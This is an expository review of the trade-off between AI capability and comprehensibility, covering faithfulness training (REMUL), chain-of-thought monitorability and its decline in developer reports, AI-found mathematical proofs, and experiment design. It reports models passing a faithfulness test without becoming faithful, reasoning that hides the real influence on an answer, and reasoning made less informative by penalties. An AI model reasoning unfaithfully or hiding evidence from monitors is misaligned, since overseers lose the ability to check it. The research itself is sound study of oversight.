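Sivakumaran and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of rewarding correctness, adding 3 points for a right answer, but the matching reward rose slowly during training and correctness hardly improved. The weights may be part of the reason, because a wrong answer that all nine continuations match earns 9 points, more than the 8 earned by a right answer with five matches.

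REMUL therefore trains for the two aims separately. It first uses reinforcement learning with the matching reward alone, then trains a small set of additional parameters on the known answers. This second stage ignores the text of the reasoning, so it puts no direct pressure on how the model reasons.

They tested faithfulness by adding a hint to the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is A. If the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its output mentioned the hint's effect. The table shows averages over four sets of reasoning problems, with Qwen3-14B as the speaker. The legibility score uses Emmons and colleagues' scale but a different grader.

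| Training | Accuracy | Hint acknowledged | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 93.2 |
| Matching reward only ("faithfulness only") | 48.1% | 69.9% | 94.7 |
| Correctness reward only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 91.1 |
| Both rewards added together | 49.8% | 63.7% | 93.2 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 94.1 |

The rows for a single reward show the conflict. Training for matches made the model easier to follow and more open about hints but less accurate, and training for correctness did the opposite. REMUL kept most of the gains from both.

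Compared with training for correctness alone, the method used by Sivakumaran and colleagues has a legibility tax of 1 point here and about 1.5 points with another speaker, Phi-4. They conclude that it avoids the usual loss of accuracy, but this is true only in comparison with the untrained model. On the largest set, 3,259 logic puzzles, the difference for Qwen3 was 2.6 points. The other three sets have only 120 to 250 questions each, so their results could easily shift by a few points by chance.

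A speaker could exploit the matching reward by stating its answer in the first few lines, so that the listeners would only have to repeat it. Another test suggests that this didn't happen. The researchers stopped the model at different points in its reasoning and made it answer immediately. After REMUL, the model needed more of its reasoning than before to get the right answer. It also became more sensitive to mistakes that the researchers inserted into the chain, which suggests that it relied more on what it had written.

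Training a model directly to acknowledge hints was a poor substitute, because the model learned to pass one test of faithfulness without becoming more faithful in general. The share of hints it acknowledged rose to 78%, but its accuracy fell to 46% and it relied less on its reasoning in the other two tests.

The variety of listeners also mattered. When all three listeners were copies of the speaker, accuracy hardly changed, but most of the gain in acknowledged hints disappeared. With one listener chosen at random, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. A listener too similar to the speaker may already share its habits, as with Hanabi programs that trained only with copies of themselves.

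### Whether readers can tell which steps mattered

Someone who can follow every line of a solution may still not know which lines made the difference. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, published in September, measured this by restarting a model from many points in its own reasoning. Let $V(s)$ be the chance that the model reaches its original answer if it continues from text $s$. If the next step is $t$, its importance, which they call its advantage, is

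$$A(s,t) = V(s + t) - V(s).$$

In one geometry problem, the model twice stopped to ask whether it had made an error, in two sentences that look almost equally important. The first time, its chance of reaching its final answer didn't change. The second time, it found a wrong sign in the position of a point, and the chance rose from 52% to 94%. Each chance is an estimate from 50 restarts.

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure it had shifted the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps met this standard. They then asked language models to find those steps by reading the text. Models without special training did little better than random guessing. The table shows how models trained on thousands of measured examples did when they picked the 0.5% of steps they rated most important.

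| Solutions | Share of picks that were consequential | Best possible given the noise in the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 55–60% | about 61% |
| Correct answer | 8–16% | about 72% |

The trained readers did about as well as possible on wrong solutions and very badly on correct ones. Wrong solutions may be easier partly because a small model often makes up its answer in the last line, which is easy to spot. In a correct solution, the consequential step is often the one where the model discovers how to solve the problem, which is the step a student would most like to find.

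No people took part, and a mathematician might do better. Most of the solutions came from a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B. A step can also be essential to an argument without being consequential in this sense. If the model would get a certain sum right every time, writing it down doesn't change the chance of success, even though the solution depends on that sum. The result shows that readers can't treat a clear solution as a record of how the model found the answer, but it isn't evidence that the text is false or useless to them.

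The restarts also showed how often the answer was effectively settled before the model wrote anything. In 24% of the small model's solutions, its chance of getting the right answer was above 50% at the first step and stayed there throughout. The share was 39% for a model about five times larger, and 61% for the small model in its "thinking" mode, which writes much longer chains. Better performance came mostly from an increase in these cases rather than from more discoveries along the way.

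### The monitorability tax

Developers can also get more informative reasoning by having the model reason at greater length. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well a second model, the monitor, could identify what a model had done by reading its chain of thought. They call this monitorability. In some tests, they changed the question, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor had to judge whether the change affected the answer. In others, the monitor had to identify which steps the model took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether the model's program cheated.

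The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Developers can usually set how much a model reasons, so a large model that reasons briefly and a small one that reasons at length may be equally capable. The small model is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power in total. OpenAI calls this extra computation the monitorability tax.

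As a rough example with invented numbers, suppose a model with 100 billion parameters solves a problem in 1,000 pieces of text, while one with 20 billion needs 8,000. Computing power is roughly proportional to parameters times length, so the small model uses $20 \times 8{,}000 / (100 \times 1{,}000) = 1.6$ times as much. The monitorability tax is then 60%, with no loss of accuracy.

In some uses, this trade-off is easier to accept than a legibility tax, since a company can pay for more computing power but can't undo a wrong answer. But the user waits longer, and the approach works only while a smaller model can match the larger one by reasoning for longer. The researchers also found a cheaper option, in which the developer asks the model follow-up questions about what it did and gives the monitor the new reasoning too.

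### What developers reported in 2026

Guan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning, at the scale of late 2025, had not materially reduced monitorability. Nine months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that monitorability had decreased substantially on the same kind of tests. At most lengths, the model's chain of thought was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

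Most of the difference came from short or empty chains that left out the evidence a monitor needed. On several tests it largely disappeared when the two models reasoned at equal length, but on others it remained. For example, when a health question included the patient's own opinion, that opinion affected Astra's answers, but its reasoning seemed to support them on independent grounds. Astra's final answers were more faithful than Sol's, in that they mentioned the opinion more often, even though its reasoning was less faithful.

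Astra also wrote less because it needed less written reasoning. OpenAI found that it could do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning, and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. Emmons and colleagues' argument still applies to the hardest problems, but to fewer of the problems people set. A legibility score wouldn't show this change, because a short chain of thought can still be legible.

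*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares such reports from three companies. Google said its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, but that its reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic still found some unfaithful reasoning in its tests, but less of it in more powerful models. In a report on an incident with its own agents, OpenAI printed plain-language versions next to excerpts from the agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals.

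These statements are hard to compare because each company uses its own definitions and tests. Davies and Bearman recommend that every company publish an average legibility score on the scale from 0 to 4 and separate tests of faithfulness. They point out that a company may hesitate to pay for monitorable reasoning unless its competitors do the same.

Developers can't fix the problem simply by penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, because the penalty can make the reasoning less informative. This happened in a small training run at Google, according to a company report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

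Readable reasoning may become rarer as models improve, even without such penalties. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Pachocki and colleagues studied what might cause this at OpenAI. Models that had become better at predicting text in their initial training, or that had certain changes in design, could solve more problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over how it words its reasoning. Both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but the researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

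## Mathematical proofs that are correct but not yet understood

In 2026 the gap between following an argument and understanding it became a pressing problem in mathematics. Language models proved major theorems, and computers fully checked some of the proofs before anyone could explain why they worked.

### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The person or model writing a proof first states the definitions and the theorem in Lean's language. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, a few axioms and results it has already checked.

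Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number $n$ is even if there is a whole number $r$ with $n = r + r$. Suppose $a = r + r$ and $b = s + s$. The author has to supply a number $t$ with $a + b = t + t$, and chooses $t = r + s$. The kernel then checks that

$$(r+r)+(s+s) = (r+s)+(r+s)$$

follows from the rules for rearranging sums.

This proof is short enough to show why the theorem is true. A formal proof of a research result can be many thousands of lines long, and the kernel checks the key idea the same way it checks a routine rearrangement. Such a proof is an extreme case of a checkable solution, because the verifier needs no mathematical insight.

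The guarantee covers only the theorem as the author typed it. If the author mistakenly defined "even" as $n = r + s$, every number would count as even, and the kernel would accept a proof of a worthless theorem. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) writes that a Lean proof of that surprising result would greatly increase Harvey's confidence in it, as long as an expert had checked the definitions and the theorem statement.

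In late October 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which states that every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c > 0$. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each on three of the variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method for which this exponent grows more slowly than $n$. Its entry on the website Hexagon reports a formal proof in Lean but carries the label "Human understanding: some parts".

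People can also check a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a new graduate student on a difficult handwritten proof. When Fortnow's adviser, Michael Sipser, asked for the intuition instead of the details, Fortnow "had nothing," despite having checked every step.

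### Solved problems as a proxy for understanding

The Fields medallist William Thurston argued in a 1994 essay, *On proof and progress in mathematics*, that mathematicians' success depends on whether their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively" about math, not on filling a quota of theorems. Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, also described human understanding as the goal of mathematical research, in a comment in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*.

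Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, quotes Thurston and explains why the distinction used to matter less. Mathematicians want to solve problems, develop theories, train students and understand the world, and progress on one of these aims usually brought progress on the others. A person who solved a hard problem often had to invent a technique, which students then learned and others applied elsewhere, so counting solved problems was a reasonable way to measure progress on the other aims.

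Tao expects AI to weaken this link, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable when people make it their target. One reason is that AI companies profit from achievements they can advertise. Another is that generative models are optimised to produce output that looks satisfactory, which makes them good at exploiting the gap between a measure and what it is meant to measure. The second reason hardly applies to the correctness of a Lean proof, since the kernel's check doesn't depend on how convincing the proof looks. But it does apply if people use the number of correct proofs to measure understanding.

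Tao divides problem solving into five stages to make its hidden aims explicit. Someone must find a proof, verify it and explain it clearly. Other mathematicians must then digest and accept it, and finally work it into the standard theory that students learn. AI speeds up the first two stages most, so proofs may pile up faster than mathematicians can complete the later stages, which Tao calls "proof indigestion".

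On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. According to *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (第一财经, 2026), they accept that language models can now solve important open problems. They object to companies using such problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a tool and a proxy for conceptual understanding. They think that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. They also complain that companies announced some solutions too hastily to identify the new ideas in them or credit earlier work.

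The medallists' prediction of damage is harder to assess than their distinction between solutions and understanding. People can still study a correct proof later, but many mathematicians learn by working on open problems, and a published solution may remove their reason to try. How serious this is depends partly on how quickly people can learn from the models' proofs.

### From a model's proof to a human explanation

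A proof from October 2026 about two classic problems shows what this work involves. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the numbers and then, for each one, searches inward from both ends of the list for two others that bring the sum to zero. This takes about $n^2$ steps, or a million for a thousand numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. Standard methods take about $n^3$ steps for a network of $n$ points.

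Most experts believed that no method could lower these exponents. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a draft from two years earlier that gives the reasons: many people had tried and failed, and the writer simply thought it was true. Researchers had also shown that many other problems would be hard if these two problems were, so a large body of theory depended on the belief.

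*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted it by solving 3SUM in about $n^{1.9992}$ steps and shortest paths in about $n^{2.9995}$. An Anthropic employee had asked Claude, an internal model, to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, but it developed the algorithm instead, writing 16 million tokens (short pieces of text) without human input. Anthropic shared the result with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September under a confidentiality agreement.

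The algorithm is for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Earlier researchers had shown how to convert both problems into a search for triangles in a network, which can be done by calculating selected entries of a matrix product $XY$. Here $X$ has $N$ rows and $D$ columns, and $Y$ has $D$ rows and $N$ columns, with $D$ much smaller than $N$. Suppose a user wants $N^2/\sqrt{D}$ of the product's $N^2$ entries.

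| Method | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|
| Calculate each wanted entry separately | $N^2\sqrt{D}$ |
| Calculate the whole product by a fast method | slightly more than $N^2$ |
| New algorithm | $N^2/D^{0.063}$ |

Fast methods repeatedly split a large multiplication into smaller ones, producing a tree of calculations whose branches end in single multiplications. The new algorithm skips every branch that none of the wanted entries requires. Each entry requires many of these single multiplications, but only one is unique to it, and it shares the rest with many other entries. Computing the wanted entries together therefore takes far fewer multiplications than computing each one separately.

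Alman and Vassilevska Williams kept essentially the same central algorithm but changed much of what surrounded it:

- They replaced the model's way of connecting the algorithm to the original problems with connections that researchers already knew.
- They avoided the specialised algebraic language usual in the field and explained the older methods from the beginning.
- They developed a version that prepares the two matrices in advance and then answers questions about any single entry. This refuted three further conjectures for sufficiently narrow matrices.
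- They worked out which other problems now have faster algorithms and which have only lost the evidence that they were hard. For example, it is now an open question whether a computer can find three points on a line among $n$ points in substantially fewer than $n^2$ steps.

They also explained why people had missed the algorithm. The two researchers had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success. The identity that worked, from the mathematician Arnold Schönhage, has an unusually sparse structure. This explanation gives others an idea of what to look for in the next identity, which a certificate of correctness alone would not.

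Anthropic used an internal model to verify the main results in Lean after the researchers had finished the paper. The researchers had used Claude to help with the writing, figures and mathematical details, so the clearer presentation isn't purely human work.

Understanding matters especially here because the speed-up has almost no practical value. For a billion numbers, $n^{1.9992}$ is less than 2% smaller than $n^2$, and the formula leaves out a constant factor that the researchers call enormous. The result is valuable because it disproves the old belief and offers a technique that others may improve.

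Two experts turned this proof into a readable paper within weeks, but proofs can appear faster than experts can explain them. On 6 October OpenAI released 712 papers at once. If each needed two experts for a month, the work would take almost 120 person-years, though many of the papers probably need less and some may not be worth the effort.

### The case for publishing results first

OpenAI accepts that work remains after a proof is found. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, from late October 2026, it describes its manuscripts as "raw research data". It asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" for three new discoveries and organise groups to understand them. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the experts on the exponential-time hypothesis include Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who introduced it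 in 1999. This addresses some of the medallists' complaints but leaves most of the explaining to people outside the company.

Some mathematicians also value the results themselves. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but calls understanding relative and in some sense a luxury. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, which no individual can fully absorb. Nguyen therefore sees formally verified machine proofs as an addition to the mathematical toolkit.

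The argument is convincing for someone who only needs to know that a theorem is true. A researcher who had assumed that 3SUM was hard can stop relying on that assumption as soon as a proof exists. The argument is less convincing for someone who wants to extend the method, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams did. With the classification, mathematicians could also divide up the proof so that each understood a part. If a model finds a proof alone, there may at first be nobody who understands any of it.

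Models might also write the explanations. Fortnow reports that Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's unreleased model, although it may be worse at finding them. Tao describes an independent test called First Proof, in which experts graded solutions to ten unpublished research problems on correctness and exposition. For seven of the problems, at least one of four AI systems produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

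Harvey helped to develop the previous fastest method for multiplying large whole numbers, but gave up trying to read OpenAI's paper about a faster one. Claude Fable 5.1 seemed to understand the paper within minutes and answered detailed questions about it, but after two weeks of hard work with the model, Harvey had understood only a small fraction of the paper. Harvey wondered whether the text was unclear only to people, who might need to ask a model to explain it in a way humans can follow.

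Smoother text won't necessarily solve this problem. Tao points out that human authors often leave signs of what they found difficult, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which help readers see where to slow down. A model may remove these signs and make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Fortnow recalls a colleague's view that a badly written proof can improve understanding because readers have to work out the details, but adds that this is no excuse for writing badly.

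### A conflict or a missing reward

An outcome reward doesn't favour clear proofs, so a model's poor exposition isn't evidence that writing clearly would make it worse at mathematics. In the 3SUM case, two people and a model made the proof clearer, and it still proved the result.

Within a single text, giving the strongest result can still conflict with giving a proof that is easy to understand. Alman and Vassilevska Williams used Claude to find algorithms with slightly better exponents, but left them out because they were significantly more complicated. After the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali likewise posted simpler proofs that don't aim for the best bounds. But mathematicians can publish a simple proof and a stronger one separately, so the field doesn't have to give up its best result to help readers.

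Whether training involves a similar tradeoff is a separate question. Claude and OpenAI's model differ in far more than their rewards for exposition, so Fortnow's comparison of them is only weak evidence that better provers write worse. A fair test would train the same model with and without a reward for exposition, then compare how many theorems each version could prove. The disputes of 2026 didn't produce this comparison, so a missing reward for exposition explains them at least as well as a true conflict between proving and explaining.

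It is hard to reward an AI for clear explanations because no program can check clarity the way Lean's kernel checks a proof. A developer could reward explanations that readers like, but readers may like the polished texts that Tao distrusts. Tao instead proposes that mathematicians give more credit for exposition and refereeing and less for being first. His rule of thumb is that mathematicians shouldn't publish a result, even one with a computer-verified proof, unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it.

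The same problem existed before AI. M. Levent Doğan, who also responded to the medallists in *Proofs and Prompts*, agrees that mathematics is about understanding but points out that universities have long judged mathematicians by their lists of publications. Doğan argues that it would be strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

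## How to measure the trade-off

Training the same model with and without a reward for explaining is a fair test of the trade-off in any task, including chess and mathematics. But two versions can't show how the loss in performance grows as the developer asks for more comprehensibility.

### What to keep the same

The developer trains versions of the same starting model with several weights $\lambda$ in the combined objective $J_{\text{result}} + \lambda J_{\text{listener}}$, including $\lambda = 0$. Each weight needs several training runs, because the result of a single run may be due to luck. All versions should use the same amount of computing power during and after training. If one version can write ten times as much text as another, it may look more capable and clearer for reasons unrelated to its objective.

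Researchers score each version on its performance $P$, such as the share of games it wins, and on the listener's gain $G$ over working alone. If the listeners or problems differ between versions, researchers have to measure how well listeners do without help, since strong club players will solve many puzzles whatever they have read.

### The trade-off frontier

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. The trade-off frontier consists of the systems that no other available system dominates. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) applies the same definition to performance and fairness, under the more common name "Pareto front".

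If $A$ is the set of systems tested, the cost of comprehensibility at a gain of at least $g$ is

$$K(g) = \max_{s \in A} P(s) \;-\; \max_{s \in A,\; G(s) \ge g} P(s).$$

The size of the trade-off is the best performance of any system minus the best performance among systems that help the listener enough. In an example with invented numbers, a developer trains one chess model at four weights.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Games won | Listener's gain (points) |
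|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 15 |
| 1 | 74% | 12 |
| 2 | 70% | 22 |

The version with $\lambda = 0.5$ dominates the one with $\lambda = 1$ because it wins more games and helps listeners more. The three versions other than $\lambda = 1$ form the frontier. A gain of at least 15 points requires giving up $80 - 79 = 1$ point of wins, and a gain of at least 20 points requires giving up $80 - 70 = 10$. Moving from $\lambda = 0.5$ to $\lambda = 2$ therefore lowers wins by 9 points and raises the gain by 7.

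Testing only $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$ would miss the gain that $\lambda = 0.5$ achieves with little loss. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends plotting a method's results across its full range of settings, which also stops researchers from showing only the most flattering setting.

A dominated version is a sign that training went badly. Under the $\lambda = 1$ objective, the dominated version scores $0.74 + 0.12 = 0.86$, while the $\lambda = 0.5$ version scores $0.79 + 0.15 = 0.94$. Perfect training at $\lambda = 1$ would therefore have found a version that scores at least $0.94$.

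Even perfect training with a weighted sum can miss part of the frontier. A version with 74% wins and a gain of 18 points would be on the frontier, but no weight would make it the best choice, because the 79% version scores higher when $\lambda$ is below 1.67 and the 70% version scores higher when $\lambda$ is above 1. A developer who needs a gain of 18 points should set that as a minimum and train for wins.

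### A comparison of 12 existing models

Roytburg and colleagues, who compared finished models instead of training their own, measured efficiency by the length of the reasoning, the share of sentences that nearly repeat an earlier one, and the number of times the model abandons one approach for another. They measured transfer by how often a weaker model could finish correct reasoning that they had cut off, with a possible cut after every third sentence. If $s_i$ is the weaker model's success rate when the cut falls in the $i$-th of $n$ equal parts of the text, the transfer score is

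$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i.$$

One transfer measure gives a score of 60% if a weaker model always succeeds once it has read 40% of the text, and never before. Another is higher when the point at which the model first succeeds varies widely between problems.

These measures conflict. Longer reasoning tended to score higher on transfer (a correlation of 0.68) but worse on variety (−0.91). No model was best on every measure, so a ranking by "legibility" depends on which measure the researcher picks.

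The table shows math results for six of the models. The last column excludes openings in which a program detected that the model had already stated the answer.

| Model | Correct answers | Length (tokens) | Transfer score | Transfer score without the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 581 | 34.7% | 29.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 748 | 35.9% | 32.3% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 93% | 2,164 | 60.0% | 43.1% |
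| Qwen3-8B | 90% | 2,377 | 43.0% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 3,456 | 54.9% | 50.7% |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 81% | 4,471 | 57.7% | 58.0% |

With the ordinary transfer score, Kimi dominates all nine less accurate models in the study, and only the first three models in the table are on the frontier. Getting a transfer score of at least 57% means giving up 3 points of accuracy. Without the openings that contain the answer, all six models are on the frontier, and getting the same score means giving up 15 points. The apparent trade-off therefore depends heavily on whether the weaker model may copy the answer. *Reasoning That Travels* makes the general point that successful transfer doesn't show how the reasoning helped the model that received it.

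Neither figure measures what a model loses when it is trained to be comprehensible, because the figures come from separate models, not versions of the same one. Roytburg and colleagues calculated each model's transfer score only from the problems that model had solved. A more accurate model solves more of the hard problems, which may lower its score and exaggerate the conflict between transfer and accuracy. Subtracting the weaker model's unaided success rate on the same problems from the score would partly correct for this. The models were also limited to 8,192 tokens, which may have kept the long-winded ones from reaching some correct answers.

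The ranking of models seems fairly robust to the choice of listener, since it was similar for different weak models and even for a much stronger one with 70 billion parameters. But when the weak models had to detect errors instead of continuing the reasoning, the results depended heavily on the listener. In mathematics, Phi-3-Mini was better at spotting planted errors in the work of models with high transfer scores (a correlation of 0.85). For the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the correlation was −0.61, and its verdicts were less accurate than chance.

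The study also tested reward models, which score a language model's answers and often supply the reward in training. On 1,761 problems that all 12 models had solved, the scores from three reward models correlated with the transfer score at between −0.05 and −0.09. An earlier version of the study, which used word puzzles instead of logic problems, found a correlation of about 0.05 across 99,528 pieces of reasoning. Training on such rewards would therefore do little to make a model write correct solutions that weaker readers can use.

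### Errors that create or hide a trade-off

A handicapped baseline can make either method look worse than it is. In Kim and Lee's comparison, the ordinary prover had to write its proof immediately, while the translator could start from finished reasoning. Unequal tuning can have the same effect. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for one size of verifier and used it for the others, so part of the difference between sizes may come from the settings.

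Researchers can also mistake style for comprehension. One small chess model in Bhaskar and colleagues' tests lost all 32 of its games, yet its explanations scored 4.94 out of 5 for fluency, well above QUEEN's 4.45. A measure that included fluency would have shown a steep trade-off between playing well and explaining well, even though the losing model had few good moves to explain.

When a model replaces human listeners in a test, the result may not apply to people. QUEEN's judge was a language model that also graded its own explanations. Kirchner and colleagues found a similar problem in a variant of their game that rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. The verifiers generally became harder to fool over the rounds, but people's accuracy in judging the solutions did not change significantly. The human test was a flawed pilot, so it can't rule out an improvement, but the verifiers'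 progress can't replace a better test with people.

Testing explanations only when the system is right misses the harm that a convincing explanation does when the system is wrong. Suppose an explanation raises the listener's success rate by 20 points when the system is right and lowers it by 30 when it is wrong. With a system that is right 90% of the time, the average gain is $0.9 \times 20 - 0.1 \times 30 = 15$ points. With one that is right 60% of the time, it is zero. Roytburg and colleagues based their main transfer scores only on correct reasoning. In a separate test on wrong reasoning, the scores were 33 points lower on average, though the problems were probably harder too.

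An explanation written after the decision can't lower performance. Kim and Lee's translator, for example, only had to copy the solver's answer. Researchers therefore have to judge a separate explainer by how much it helps the listener.

### A chess experiment

An experiment that avoids these errors could start from the first version of QUEEN that wrote full explanations, which had a rating of 1782. Researchers would continue its training at four weights (0, 0.3, 1 and 3), with three runs for each. Every version would write its explanation before its move, and the same length limit would apply to all explanations.

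The performance reward would be high when Stockfish finds that the move keeps most of the player's winning chance. For the listener's reward, several different small language models would read the explanation and then choose a move in a new position with the same idea. The reward would measure how much better they choose with the explanation than without it. People would take part only in the final test, because training needs far more judgements than they could make.

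A fifth version would output only moves, and its advantage over the version with $\lambda = 0$ would measure how much writing any explanation at all weakens play.

The listeners would be 600 club players with Lichess ratings between 1000 and 1500. The researchers would randomly assign them to six groups of 100.

| Groups | What the players see |
|---|---|
| Four groups, one per weight | That version's move and explanation |
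| Separate explainer | The move of the $\lambda = 0$ version, with an explanation from a second model trained only to help listeners |
| No explanation | The move of the $\lambda = 0$ version and the line it expects |

The test would have four steps:

1. Players solve 20 puzzles without help.
2. They study 20 other positions, choosing a move in each before they see the material for their group. The researchers pick positions in which all versions recommend the same good move, so that only the explanations differ.
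3. A week later, players solve 20 new puzzles based on the same ideas, again without help.
4. They then see 20 more recommendations with the material for their group and accept or reject each one. Half are mistakes, which Bhaskar and colleagues define as moves that lower the expected win rate by at least 10% compared with Stockfish's choice.

Half the players would get the two sets of puzzles in the opposite order, in case one set is easier. The week's delay tests whether players learned anything, which the experiment with written plans for chess puzzles did not test.

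Researchers would measure the listener's gain mainly as a group's improvement from step 1 to step 3, minus the improvement of the group without explanations. They would use step 4 to score checking separately, as the share of good moves accepted minus the share of mistakes accepted, so a player who accepts every move would score zero. They would draw one frontier for learning and another for checking, since the version that teaches best may not be the easiest to check.

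If players solve about half the puzzles, chance alone gives each player's improvement a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. With 100 players in each group, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of at least 2.2 points, so a 7-point difference would probably be real.

To measure performance, the three models trained at each weight would together play 1,000 games against engines of similar strength, with the same computing power per move. By the Elo formula, the difference between two weights would have a standard error of about 16 points, plus any variation between training runs. The experiment could therefore probably detect a loss of 50 Elo points, but not one of 10.
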